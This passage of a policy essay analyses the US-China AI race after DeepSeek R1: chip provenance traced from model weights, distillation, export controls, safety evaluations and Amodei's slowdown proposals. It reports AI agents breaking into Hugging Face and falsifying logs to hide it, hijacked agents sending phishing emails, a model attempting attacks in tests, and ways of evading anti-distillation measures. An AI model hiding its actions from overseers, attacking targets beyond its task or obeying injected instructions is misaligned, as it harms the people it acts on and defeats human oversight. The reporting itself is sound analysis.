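K3.1 Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with more training, so the six models probably came from five training runs. Earlier models from all four companies matched Hopper chips. The same was true of the newest models DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun. He found no Nvidia pattern in Meituan's LongCat, which fits the company's claim to have trained it on Chinese chips.

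The main limitation is that the pattern identifies only the chip that created the starting values. A developer could create them on one machine and train on another, though it is hard to see why anyone with enough Blackwells to start a model would move it to slower hardware. The weights also don't show who owned the chips, where they were or whether anyone broke a law. Blackwells in Inner Mongolia would almost certainly have been there illegally, but renting them in Malaysia may have been legal at the time.

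DePue also considered AMD's MI300X, which is subject to export controls too. With only 148 or 152 of its 304 processing units switched on, it produces the same layout as a Blackwell chip. He ruled it out for V4-Flash because the two companies' chips gave different results for 377 of the surviving values, and the published model matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. He could not run this check on the other five models but thought AMD chips were very unlikely, since a developer would have had to disable half of each one.

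In the first few days, outsiders did little to confirm the results. DePue said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked them, but he didn't name anyone, and both companies compete with the Chinese developers. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese report, adds that the public code repository lacked data for V4 Pro and K3.1 Pro on 14 November and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. The Chinese companies had not commented, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. But anyone can download the weights and rent a B300, so a false claim about exact matches would be easy to expose.

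The method may not work for much longer. The official who spoke to Reuters had expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American chips before releasing its next model. DeepSeek evidently left them in V4, but DePue found no readable pattern in V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek may have removed the pattern from the weights, changed its software or used other chips, and the missing pattern alone can't show which.

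### Claims that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei chips

When V4 came out, some publications described it as a breakthrough for Chinese hardware. AI Central's *The Middle Kingdom Moves* reported that DeepSeek had trained it on Huawei Ascend 950 and Cambricon chips, and called it the largest open-weight model trained on non-Nvidia hardware. The article cited Huawei's launch-day statement that its Ascend clusters supported V4.

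Huawei's statement was about running the finished model. A developer can train a model on one company's chips and run it on another's, as DeepSeek had planned to do after its failed Ascend run in 2025. ChinaTalk wrote in *DeepSeek V4* that training had still used Nvidia chips. It also translated a Chinese blogger's analysis of how DeepSeek had prepared the model for Chinese chips. V4 used an open 4-bit number format that several manufacturers' chips can support, and DeepSeek had written much of its low-level code in a language that can be translated for different chips. One of its main programs for moving data between the model's experts already ran on Ascend. These choices make it easier to switch suppliers, but they don't show that DeepSeek had switched for training.

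DeepSeek never claimed to have trained V4 on Huawei chips. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the documentation of the 4,000 most downloaded open-weight models in May 2026. It noted that DeepSeek was widely reported to train on Huawei's Ascend chips but had not disclosed doing so. Zhipu was the only notable developer that had disclosed training on them. The best evidence so far is DePue's test on a B300, which suggests that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips.

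This weakens one of the main arguments that the controls backfired. If DeepSeek had trained V4 on Huawei chips, Huawei would have produced a working substitute within about 15 months of R1. LongCat suggests that China can now train a large model on its own chips, but V4 can't be counted as a second example.

### A few thousand chips or millions

Amodei had argued that good enforcement could keep millions of chips out of China even if it failed to stop 50,000. DePue's estimates are well below the smaller number. He got them by dividing the calculations in a training run by what one chip could do in the time available:

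chips = (6 × parameters used per token × training tokens) ÷ (chip speed × 35% × length of run)

He assumed that developers achieve 35% of a chip's theoretical speed and that most runs lasted two to three months. For V3, the same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, a range that includes the 2,048 DeepSeek had disclosed. But his assumptions for the newer models can't be checked against the weights, and he said he wasn't confident in the estimates. News reports gave higher figures than the table, with 3,000 chips for V4 Pro and 4,500 for K3, so he seems to have revised his estimates.

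The V4 Pro figure is at least plausible. With 2,250 chips running for 75 days, the training would take:

2,250 × 75 × 24 ≈ 4.1 million chip-hours

That is about half the 7.9 million hours it would take on H800s at V3's efficiency, and a Blackwell chip is a little more than twice as fast as an H800.

The five runs would have needed about 6,600 to 9,250 chips if they had all happened at once. Developing a model takes much more computing power than its final run, so the companies probably had access to several times as many chips. That is still the scale of leak Amodei had predicted. The $3 billion of smuggling through Malaysia is also below the $10 billion he thought would be hard to hide.

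But his argument had two weaknesses. First, besides smuggling, China got chips through TSMC's illegal production for Huawei, which had already reached the scale that he thought enforcement could prevent. Second, a few thousand good chips were enough to train a model about half a year behind the frontier.

Amodei could answer that he was worried about future systems that would need millions of chips. If costs fall fourfold a year, as he guessed, a system that needs a million chips today would need about 62,500 in two years. Two years is the longest lead he thought the controls could achieve, so the study is compatible with his plan.

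The study also makes it harder to test the prediction by Ball and the Foundation for American Innovation that Blackwell chips would widen the American advantage. At least some Chinese developers had Blackwells too, so a steady Chinese lag doesn't show that the chips matter less than Ball and the foundation thought.

### Distillation from R1 to 2026

American companies also believed that their models were helping Chinese developers. In the last week of January 2025, OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had broken the terms of service for OpenAI's models by distilling them. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of this, but neither he nor OpenAI published it.

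Mowshowitz thought DeepSeek had probably broken the terms, but that this explained little. He considered V3 the impressive achievement, thought it owed nothing to distillation, and said it was "very wrong" to call R1 mainly a distilled model. He thought DeepSeek had followed quickly with R1 once o1 showed what was possible, and that no rule could prevent this.

The technical evidence mostly supports Mowshowitz on R1. OpenAI showed o1's users only a summary of the model's reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply record all of it. R1-Zero had also learned to reason without worked examples, and did so almost as well as R1. DeepSeek's researchers told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not copied reasoning from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. They acknowledged that V3-Base had learned from web pages, some containing text written by other companies' models. Mowshowitz was probably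 too confident about V3, since nobody outside DeepSeek has seen its training data.

The accusations became much more specific in 2026. Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* summarises the evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published early that year. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, which leaves only about 3 million for DeepSeek and Moonshot together. In an April memo, the White House accused foreign organisations, mainly Chinese ones, of distillation on an "industrial" scale.

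In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Alibaba collected more than 151 million of them, mostly on software engineering and long tasks.

Distillation is an ordinary technique, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) pointed out that OpenAI sells customers tools for it. The dispute is about taking a model's outputs without permission, often through accounts that hide the user's identity.

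The Chinese developers have denied the accusations, according to Ahmed. Anthropic competes with them, and outsiders can't check its records of who sent which messages. Other evidence makes a blanket denial hard to believe. A former ByteDance researcher said that some Chinese laboratories distilled Claude "just to be fast", according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, which suggests that some distillation had been happening. One reported reason for the ban was fear of the White House, but according to the Chinese outlet LatePost, Zhang also thought that copying Claude could help ByteDance catch up with it but never overtake it.

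Some Chinese models have also identified themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. That is weaker evidence, because a model can learn to do this from the many conversations with both that are on the web.

### What distillation is worth

American companies now use more than half their computing power for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. Those methods take a lot of computing power because a model has to make many attempts to find a few good ones. A company that distills the finished model gets the good attempts directly.

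Training on a stronger model's outputs can save a lot of computation. In the R1 paper, Guo and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways. It solved 73% of the AIME 2024 problems after training on R1's outputs, compared with 47% after a long run of reinforcement learning.

According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the Institute for Progress used results like these to estimate how much distillation helps China. The institute started with the 13-month lead that the US should get from a 16-fold advantage in computing power, after counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It then estimated that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

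A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so the estimate converts into chips as follows:

13 months ÷ 4 doublings = 3.25 months per doubling

6.5 months ÷ 3.25 = 2 doublings = 4 times as many chips

On this estimate, distillation helps the Chinese companies that use it as much as quadrupling their computing power would. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly thought the gap could almost double without distillation.

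The estimate leaves a lag of 6.5 months, close to what Epoch AI measures. This agreement offers only limited support for the estimate, because the American advantage may be only sevenfold, and ChinaTalk would add two months to a measured lag of about seven to account for unreleased American models. The table shows how much distillation and other factors would still have to explain in each case.

| American advantage in computing power | Lag expected from computing power | Actual lag | Left to explain | Equivalent gain in chips |
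|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 4 times |
| 16 times | 13 months | 9 months | 4 months | 2.3 times |
| 7 times | 9.1 months | 6.5 months | 2.6 months | 1.8 times |
| 7 times | 9.1 months | 9 months | 0.1 months | None |

In the last case, China's smaller supply of chips would explain its whole lag, and distillation would not have helped China overall. That seems unlikely given how many messages Chinese companies appear to have collected.

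The experiments behind the estimate are also a poor match for what Chinese companies do now. DeepSeek trained its small models on the output of a much larger one, including its full reasoning. K3 and V4 Pro are already very large, and most of the reasoning is hidden in the American models their developers might copy. The number of messages doesn't measure how useful they were, either. An agent may exchange dozens of messages to fix one bug, and a developer may throw away most of what it collects.

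Several researchers think distillation gets too much credit. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that outputs from the best models are an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but denies that they are the main cause of Chinese progress. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, described most distillation as fairly harmless work, such as using a model to clean up existing data. He thought distillation could greatly improve a particular skill, but that the campaigns Anthropic had described in early 2026 had very mixed effects.

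The claim that distilled models are always inferior copies may also be too simple. The White House memo said that they only appear to match the originals on selected tests. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of Zhipu's GLM-5.1. That example may not have held for long, since by July GLM-5.1's successor was far behind the best American models at hacking. But a model that beats the one it copied, even briefly, must have learned something from another source.

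ChinaTalk argued that distillation was only one advantage of coming second. Chinese developers could also read about methods that American companies had already proved, and buy training problems and datasets for less a few months after American companies had paid full price. ChinaTalk therefore suspected that following the United States was worth more than 6.5 months in total. It doubted that Chinese companies made up the difference through greater efficiency because, as RAND argued, companies with more chips can run more experiments.

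That last step is the weakest, because it infers who discovered more from a general rule about who should, and DeepSeek did find large savings that American companies had not published. Epoch AI treated both distillation and talent as possible explanations for how companies with few chips keep up. Access to Blackwells could be another if the estimates of China's computing power missed some of them. Distillation probably explains part of the difference, and perhaps a large part in coding, where Anthropic's figures are highest and Chinese models are closest to American ones. The evidence doesn't justify attributing all 6.5 months of the difference to distillation.

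### Cutting off the copies

Anthropic and OpenAI began to close this channel in the second half of 2026. They fixed a flaw, discovered in August, that had exposed their models' full reasoning, and improved their detection of suspicious accounts. Anthropic also began charging for requests that its models refuse, so failed attempts now cost money. Anthropic estimated that these measures had cut the data collected by 90% to 99% and might cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI said its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning had fallen from 54% to under 1%.

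Anthropic expected distillers to find ways around the measures. ChinaTalk describes Chinese resellers who offer access to Claude through foreign accounts and, in some cases, also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. In coding, a company can hide how its model reasons but not which files the model edits or which tests it runs, because those actions happen on the customer's computer. A Chinese developer can copy the actions, test whether the code works and continue training with reinforcement learning.

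If the measures against distillation keep working, and distillation does put Chinese models half a year ahead of where they would otherwise be, those models should fall further behind American ones during 2027. The rental rule could also have that effect.

This dependence also bears on the dispute between Smith, who thought American safety rules would give China the lead, and Mowshowitz, who thought following was easier than leading. ChinaTalk argued that if American companies held back each new model for six months of safety testing, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to copy it, so the real gap might hardly change and could even grow. It thought limits on American companies' computing power would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it.

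If that argument is right, the United States has more room for caution than Smith allowed, though less if much of China's progress is its own. The argument also applies more easily to delays of a few months than to a long pause, because in a long pause Chinese developers would run out of American work to copy and have to try to lead. Zhang Yiming already wanted ByteDance to start learning how to lead.

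## How governments and developers acted after R1

The people who argued over R1 also predicted how governments and companies would act. Hawks expected Chinese companies to serve the state, and some thought an American lead would leave room for caution. Opponents of the race expected American officials and companies to cite China as a reason to drop precautions, and they hoped Beijing would accept shared rules.

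### What R1 changed in Washington

Several American actions in early 2025 were clearly responses to DeepSeek. On 27 January Donald Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Two days later Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, and by the end of the month the governor of Texas had banned DeepSeek's app from state government devices. In April a House subcommittee held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive", and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report that presented the company as a tool for spying and evading chip controls. Most of these measures concerned the app and the data it collected, not R1's weights, which an American company could run on its own servers without sending data to China.

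The larger decisions are harder to attribute to R1. Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, on 21 January, one day after the release. The companies had been preparing it for months, and construction had already started in Texas. Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety on the day R1 came out. On 23 January, when few people outside the field had heard of the model, he signed an order requiring a national AI plan within 180 days.

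The White House published that plan in July as *Winning the Race*, and it opens by comparing AI to the space race. The plan recommends that the government encourage American open-weight models and that CAISI test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. These two recommendations look like responses to R1. However, the order had already made American dominance in AI the goal, so R1 can explain some of the plan's contents but not its purpose.

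Some people did cite China when arguing against precautions. In a March 2025 submission, OpenAI named DeepSeek and asked the federal government to override state laws on advanced models. In May, Sam Altman told a Senate hearing on winning the AI race that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Two years earlier, he had asked the Senate to create an agency to license powerful models. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, saying that the United States was in a race with its adversaries and that companies needed freedom from burdensome rules.

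Only the first of these cases relied on R1 by name. American companies disliked state regulation before January 2025 and would have opposed it without R1, so the release mostly gave them a better example to cite. The race argument clearly had some influence, because officials used it to justify attacking specific laws.

R1 probably had more influence on openness. A few days after the sell-off, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about publishing its models. That August OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019. Anthropic, by contrast, restricted access in September 2025, barring companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, anywhere in the world, from using its models. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, described the ban to a Senate hearing that December. He called access to advanced chips the most significant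 factor within US control that could let China close the gap. Anthropic had held that view before R1.

### Beijing's hold on its AI companies

On the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang Wenfeng attended a meeting with China's premier, Li Qiang. Four weeks later he attended a symposium in Beijing to which Xi Jinping had invited business leaders. By March, the Wall Street Journal had reported that the Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information had reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely. Matt Sheehan had expected R1 to bring DeepSeek more political scrutiny, and it did so in less than two months.

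The Chinese state also intervened in business decisions. Officials urged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips, which contributed to a failed training run, and discouraged companies from buying the Nvidia chips that Washington permitted. The founders of Manus, which makes an AI agent, started the business in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December, but Chinese authorities blocked the sale, evidently considering the company still subject to their control. Beijing has also proposed rules that would require official approval for exports of AI technology.

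Hawks can cite these cases as proof that a Chinese AI company is never fully private. OpenAI had argued in March 2025 that the Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models, and a government that can block the sale of a company based in Singapore could presumably do that too. But the same cases show that the companies and the state wanted different things, and Beijing would not have needed to stop the companies if they had simply been arms of the state. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips when it could, and the founders of Manus tried to sell to an American company.

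American pressure explains part of the timing. China has more reason to insist on Huawei's chips when Washington can cut off Nvidia's at any time, and its approval rules for technology exports resemble the licences that the United States requires for chips. Beijing added recommendation algorithms to its list of controlled exports in 2020, two years before the first American rules on AI chips, in response to Trump's attempt to force the sale of TikTok. American pressure doesn't explain China's control over what chatbots may say, which grew out of domestic censorship and would exist without any contest over chips.

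Beijing probably always had the power to direct these companies, and the contest with the United States gave it more occasions to use it. Using that power has a drawback for China, because the push towards Huawei probably delayed V4. The same power could make cooperation easier in one respect, because Beijing could make its developers keep an international agreement if it wanted to.

### How Chinese developers handled safety

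Amodei made the best-known accusation about R1's safety in the *ChinaTalk* interview of 5 February 2025 (Schneider, 2025). Anthropic tests whether models will provide information about biological weapons that people can't easily find in textbooks or through Google. Amodei said R1 had done worse than nearly every other model Anthropic had tested and had no blocks at all against producing such information. He did not think R1 was literally dangerous yet, but he thought later models might be, and he advised DeepSeek to take the problem seriously.

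Anthropic did not publish the test, so outsiders could not compare its questions with the ones Anthropic gave American models. A month later, Anthropic repeated in a submission to the White House that R1 answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the wording was obviously malicious. That claim is about how often R1 refused, not whether its answers were correct. A model that never refuses but gets the biology wrong is less dangerous than one that usually refuses but can answer correctly.

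The US government's tests had similar results. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, including R1 and an updated version from May. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the updated R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Agents running on the updated R1 were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malicious software.

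The commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI, presented the results as a warning against relying on foreign AI. But DeepSeek's own account is compatible with them. The *Nature* paper, published the same month, includes a safety assessment that DeepSeek expanded after peer reviewers asked for more detail. In it, DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's. It also acknowledged that because R1 reasons better, someone who gets around its safeguards could obtain more workable plans for tasks such as making explosives. DeepSeek rated the model's safety much higher with a separate filter screening conversations.

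That filter protects people who use DeepSeek's own service, but anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without it. DeepSeek could only advise them to add something similar. The assessment also came out eight months after the weights. Still, it was more than many developers have submitted to a scientific journal, and it shows that DeepSeek would discuss safety in detail when reviewers asked.

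Nobody imposed the same requirement on V4. Its documents reportedly contain nothing about safeguards, although V4 was a much more capable model. This is hard to reconcile with the commitments that DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed through an industry alliance in December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for serious risks before release, and be more open about how they manage those risks. DeepSeek may have tested V4 without publishing the results, but a promise of openness means little if a company can skip it for its most important release in over a year. Moonshot's record is no more reassuring, as K3 attempted attacks in the British and American tests despite its safeguards.

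American safeguards were stronger, but they did not prevent the most serious incident of 2026. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in, as VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* recounts. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The tests of R1 measured how easily a person could misuse a model, but the agents at Hugging Face attacked a target that nobody had given them. A lead over China does not protect against agents acting this way.

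### The dialogue with Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, and Xinhua called the exchanges candid and constructive (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). A few days later Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The first meeting was due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

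ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two countries' official texts, which are almost identical. Both describe an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", and neither commits either country to limit anything. They use different names for the technology because Trump had decided to call it "super intelligence" and China kept "AI". The Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

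Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for an incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and appoint technical staff to handle the reports. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan, now at Brookings, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

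Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set further aims before the next summit. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he wanted the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models and to warn each other of serious incidents. Sharing testing practice would do more for safety, because a warning comes after something has gone wrong.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not conduct major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The official Chinese account was vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should work together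 to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

The understanding is broader than Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also weaker, because it is oral, while the White House put the nuclear agreement in writing. The phrase "major military actions" is very vague, and neither leader proposed a way to check compliance. So far the dialogue has produced this statement of principle and a plan for a channel. That is more than RUSI's pessimistic assessment after the Paris summit suggested, but it does not yet require either country to slow AI development, test a model or admit inspectors.

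Trump's account was contradictory. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as announcing "joint guardrails" and saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Trump also said that whoever wins in AI wins, and that he would oppose rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition and that the United States had to stay ahead. He added that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models, which was false after the Hugging Face break-in.

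Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the relationship could support. He thought cooperation was harder because China was close enough to believe it could catch up. Goldstein and Salib had instead predicted that close competitors would be more willing to stop racing. China trailed by about half a year both before and after the talks started, so they can't show who is right.

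They are better evidence on whether chip controls rule out negotiation. Mowshowitz's combination of withholding chips and offering to talk had looked politically difficult in 2025. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres, and the meeting still went ahead. Bessent mentioned both the tighter limits and the understanding with Xi in one interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An agreement that required real concessions from China would be a harder test, because Beijing could then ask for chips in return.

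### The lead as time for slowing down

In the same autumn, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the American industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helped to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face attack, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

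Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could verify its safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the speed of development. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei did not propose to stop training models, and he thought progress would still seem fast.

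The lead over China matters at the second step. In passages that Qian quotes, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, because otherwise Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. If American companies could build a dangerously capable system in January and Chinese companies could build one in July, the Americans could spend up to six months making theirs safe. If they took eight, the Chinese companies would have such a system first. Amodei therefore wanted to keep the lead "as large as possible".

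This is the plan Amodei had described to ChinaTalk in 2025, except that he had spoken then of using part of a two-year lead that chip controls might create, and now he had to work with the lead that existed. On 30 November he published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote in it that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That range is at or above most of the measured lags.

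According to the sequel, Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. It had also imposed a 14-day wait before any newly trained frontier model could be used for research on later models, except for safety research. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted Congress to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every developer. The table compares these periods with the lead, on the pessimistic assumption that every day of waiting shortens it by a day.

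| Delay | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own waiting period) | 8% | 4% |
| 6 weeks (Anthropic's postponed training) | 23% | 12% |
| 60 days (proposed law, minimum) | 33% | 16% |
| 90 days (proposed law, maximum) | 49% | 25% |
| 1 year | 200% | 100% |
| 2 years | 400% | 200% |

Each of the first four delays would not exceed the lead if it happened once, but a waiting period for every new model could add up. If companies lost the full 90 days with each generation, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations. The actual loss should be smaller, because people could continue their research with older models while they waited.

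The last two rows are a bigger problem for Amodei. In the September essay he argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. By his own rule, a lead of 6 to 12 months allows a delay of at most a year. The second year would have to come from a wider lead or from China slowing down too, so the third step of his plan is more important than its position at the end suggests.

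### Whether the United States has more time than the lag suggests

Several writers thought Amodei's rule was too strict, because it assumes that China would keep going at full speed while the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk put Chinese models six to seven months behind, but estimated that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. In the extreme case where a slowdown left them nothing to follow, American companies could take a year longer and remain slightly ahead. Chinese developers would still learn from the models already on sale, so the usable time is probably between the two estimates.

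In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agreed that the American lead was larger than Amodei suggested, especially if China had to advance the frontier by itself. He thought the United States had room to take reasonable precautions and had other ways to restrain China.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) measured the US lead in chips instead of months. The United States had about nine times China's AI computing power, and he argued that this advantage would matter more as AI improved, since more chips would mean more AI researchers running more experiments. A country that slowed its research but kept its chips could use them to speed up again if it needed to. Parrack considered several ways this could go wrong, such as China pooling its chips when American companies could not, or export controls failing during the slowdown.

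Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in 2025 that a tenfold advantage in computing power amounted to a lead of one or two years, and that safety rules affected the race so little that nobody could be sure in which direction. This is convincing for smaller precautions, such as tests and reports, but it applies less to a legal speed limit on AI research, which is meant to have a large effect.

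Recursive self-improvement could change all these calculations. If AI makes research much faster, a month's delay means giving up more progress than it used to, and a six-month lag may mean a much larger gap in ability. The leader then has more to lose by waiting, just when Amodei thinks waiting is most necessary.

American competitors were the tighter constraint on Anthropic. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. A law could solve that problem without an agreement with China. However, *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reported in September that Trump opposed calls to slow down and stressed the importance of keeping the lead.

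China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to blunt China's advance and said that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The newspaper has an obvious interest in discrediting American controls, but Amodei did ask for tighter ones in the same essays, including three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. His plan requires holding China back in its second step and having China's trust in its third. China Daily nevertheless supported the planned dialogue and argued that the two countries should cooperate wherever neither could manage the consequences alone.

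### Whether any lead would feel large enough

Qian doubted that a larger lead would ever make the United States slow down. On a visit to Washington, she heard several people say that tighter export controls and measures against distillation would put the country further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. She asked how far ahead was far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from the policies they supported that their real answer was "the larger, the better".

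Qian put this down to the same anxiety that made China seem to be catching up. People who wanted to keep racing pointed to Chinese strengths other than model quality, and she examined six of them. Talent, electricity and data supposedly help China to build AI. The other three were commercial success, the popularity of its open models and the spread of AI through its economy. She argued that most people who cited these strengths had confused ambitions with achievements, or resources with useful abilities.

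She cited research showing that of 100 Chinese-born AI specialists working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and Chinese salaries were roughly an eighth of American ones. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't make up for a lack of chips. Chinese text makes up about 1.1% of the web, so companies in both countries train on much the same material. She thought that China's talent, lower salaries, electricity and data would not let it overtake during a slowdown.

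These replies are strong against the claim that China has a hidden advantage, but weaker against the ordinary concern that the lead is hard to measure. Estimates of V4's lag ranged from two months to eight, and a government that planned a six-month slowdown based on the higher figure could lose its lead if the lower one was right. This uncertainty is a good reason to plan a slowdown shorter than the estimated lead, but it does not justify ruling out a slowdown altogether.

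Amodei's rule also avoids part of Qian's objection because it sets no minimum lead for slowing down. A six-month lead allows up to six months of delay, and a two-month lead allows up to two. Amodei had acted on the rule when Anthropic postponed a training run while he thought China was at most a year behind. So at least one prominent hawk had considered the existing lead large enough for a small delay.

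But one company's six-week delay is far less than a national slowdown, and the US government's behaviour supports Qian. After Shenzhen, Trump said the United States was leading "by a lot" and still described AI as something to win. Bessent called the American lead obvious and concluded that it had to continue. Anthropic had likewise described the main task as avoiding "squandering our advantage", which makes any use of the lead sound like waste. If officials who believe they are far ahead still think it is too risky to slow down, a few more months of lead are unlikely to change their minds.

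Bauschard (2026) had raised a related problem in September in *The Race to What?*. Amodei never specified which capabilities the United States had to lead in, by how much or for how long, so nobody can tell when the lead is safe to use. Bauschard also asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances.

Amodei has reasons besides China for refusing to stop. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes a passage in which he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", citing AI's benefits, his belief that companies can build it safely, and the danger of authoritarian states getting there first. Mowshowitz wanted him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. If he would, an agreement with China could remove his objection;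 otherwise, he would oppose a full pause however the lead changed.

One way around Qian's problem is to decide in advance which dangers would justify slowing down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues proposed setting thresholds for when automated AI research becomes a severe risk, and giving companies incentives to move resources into safer work once they cross a threshold. They also wanted to extend the American lead to gain time and bargaining power. But under their scheme, tests of American models would show when to slow down, and the government could run those tests without knowing exactly how far behind China was.
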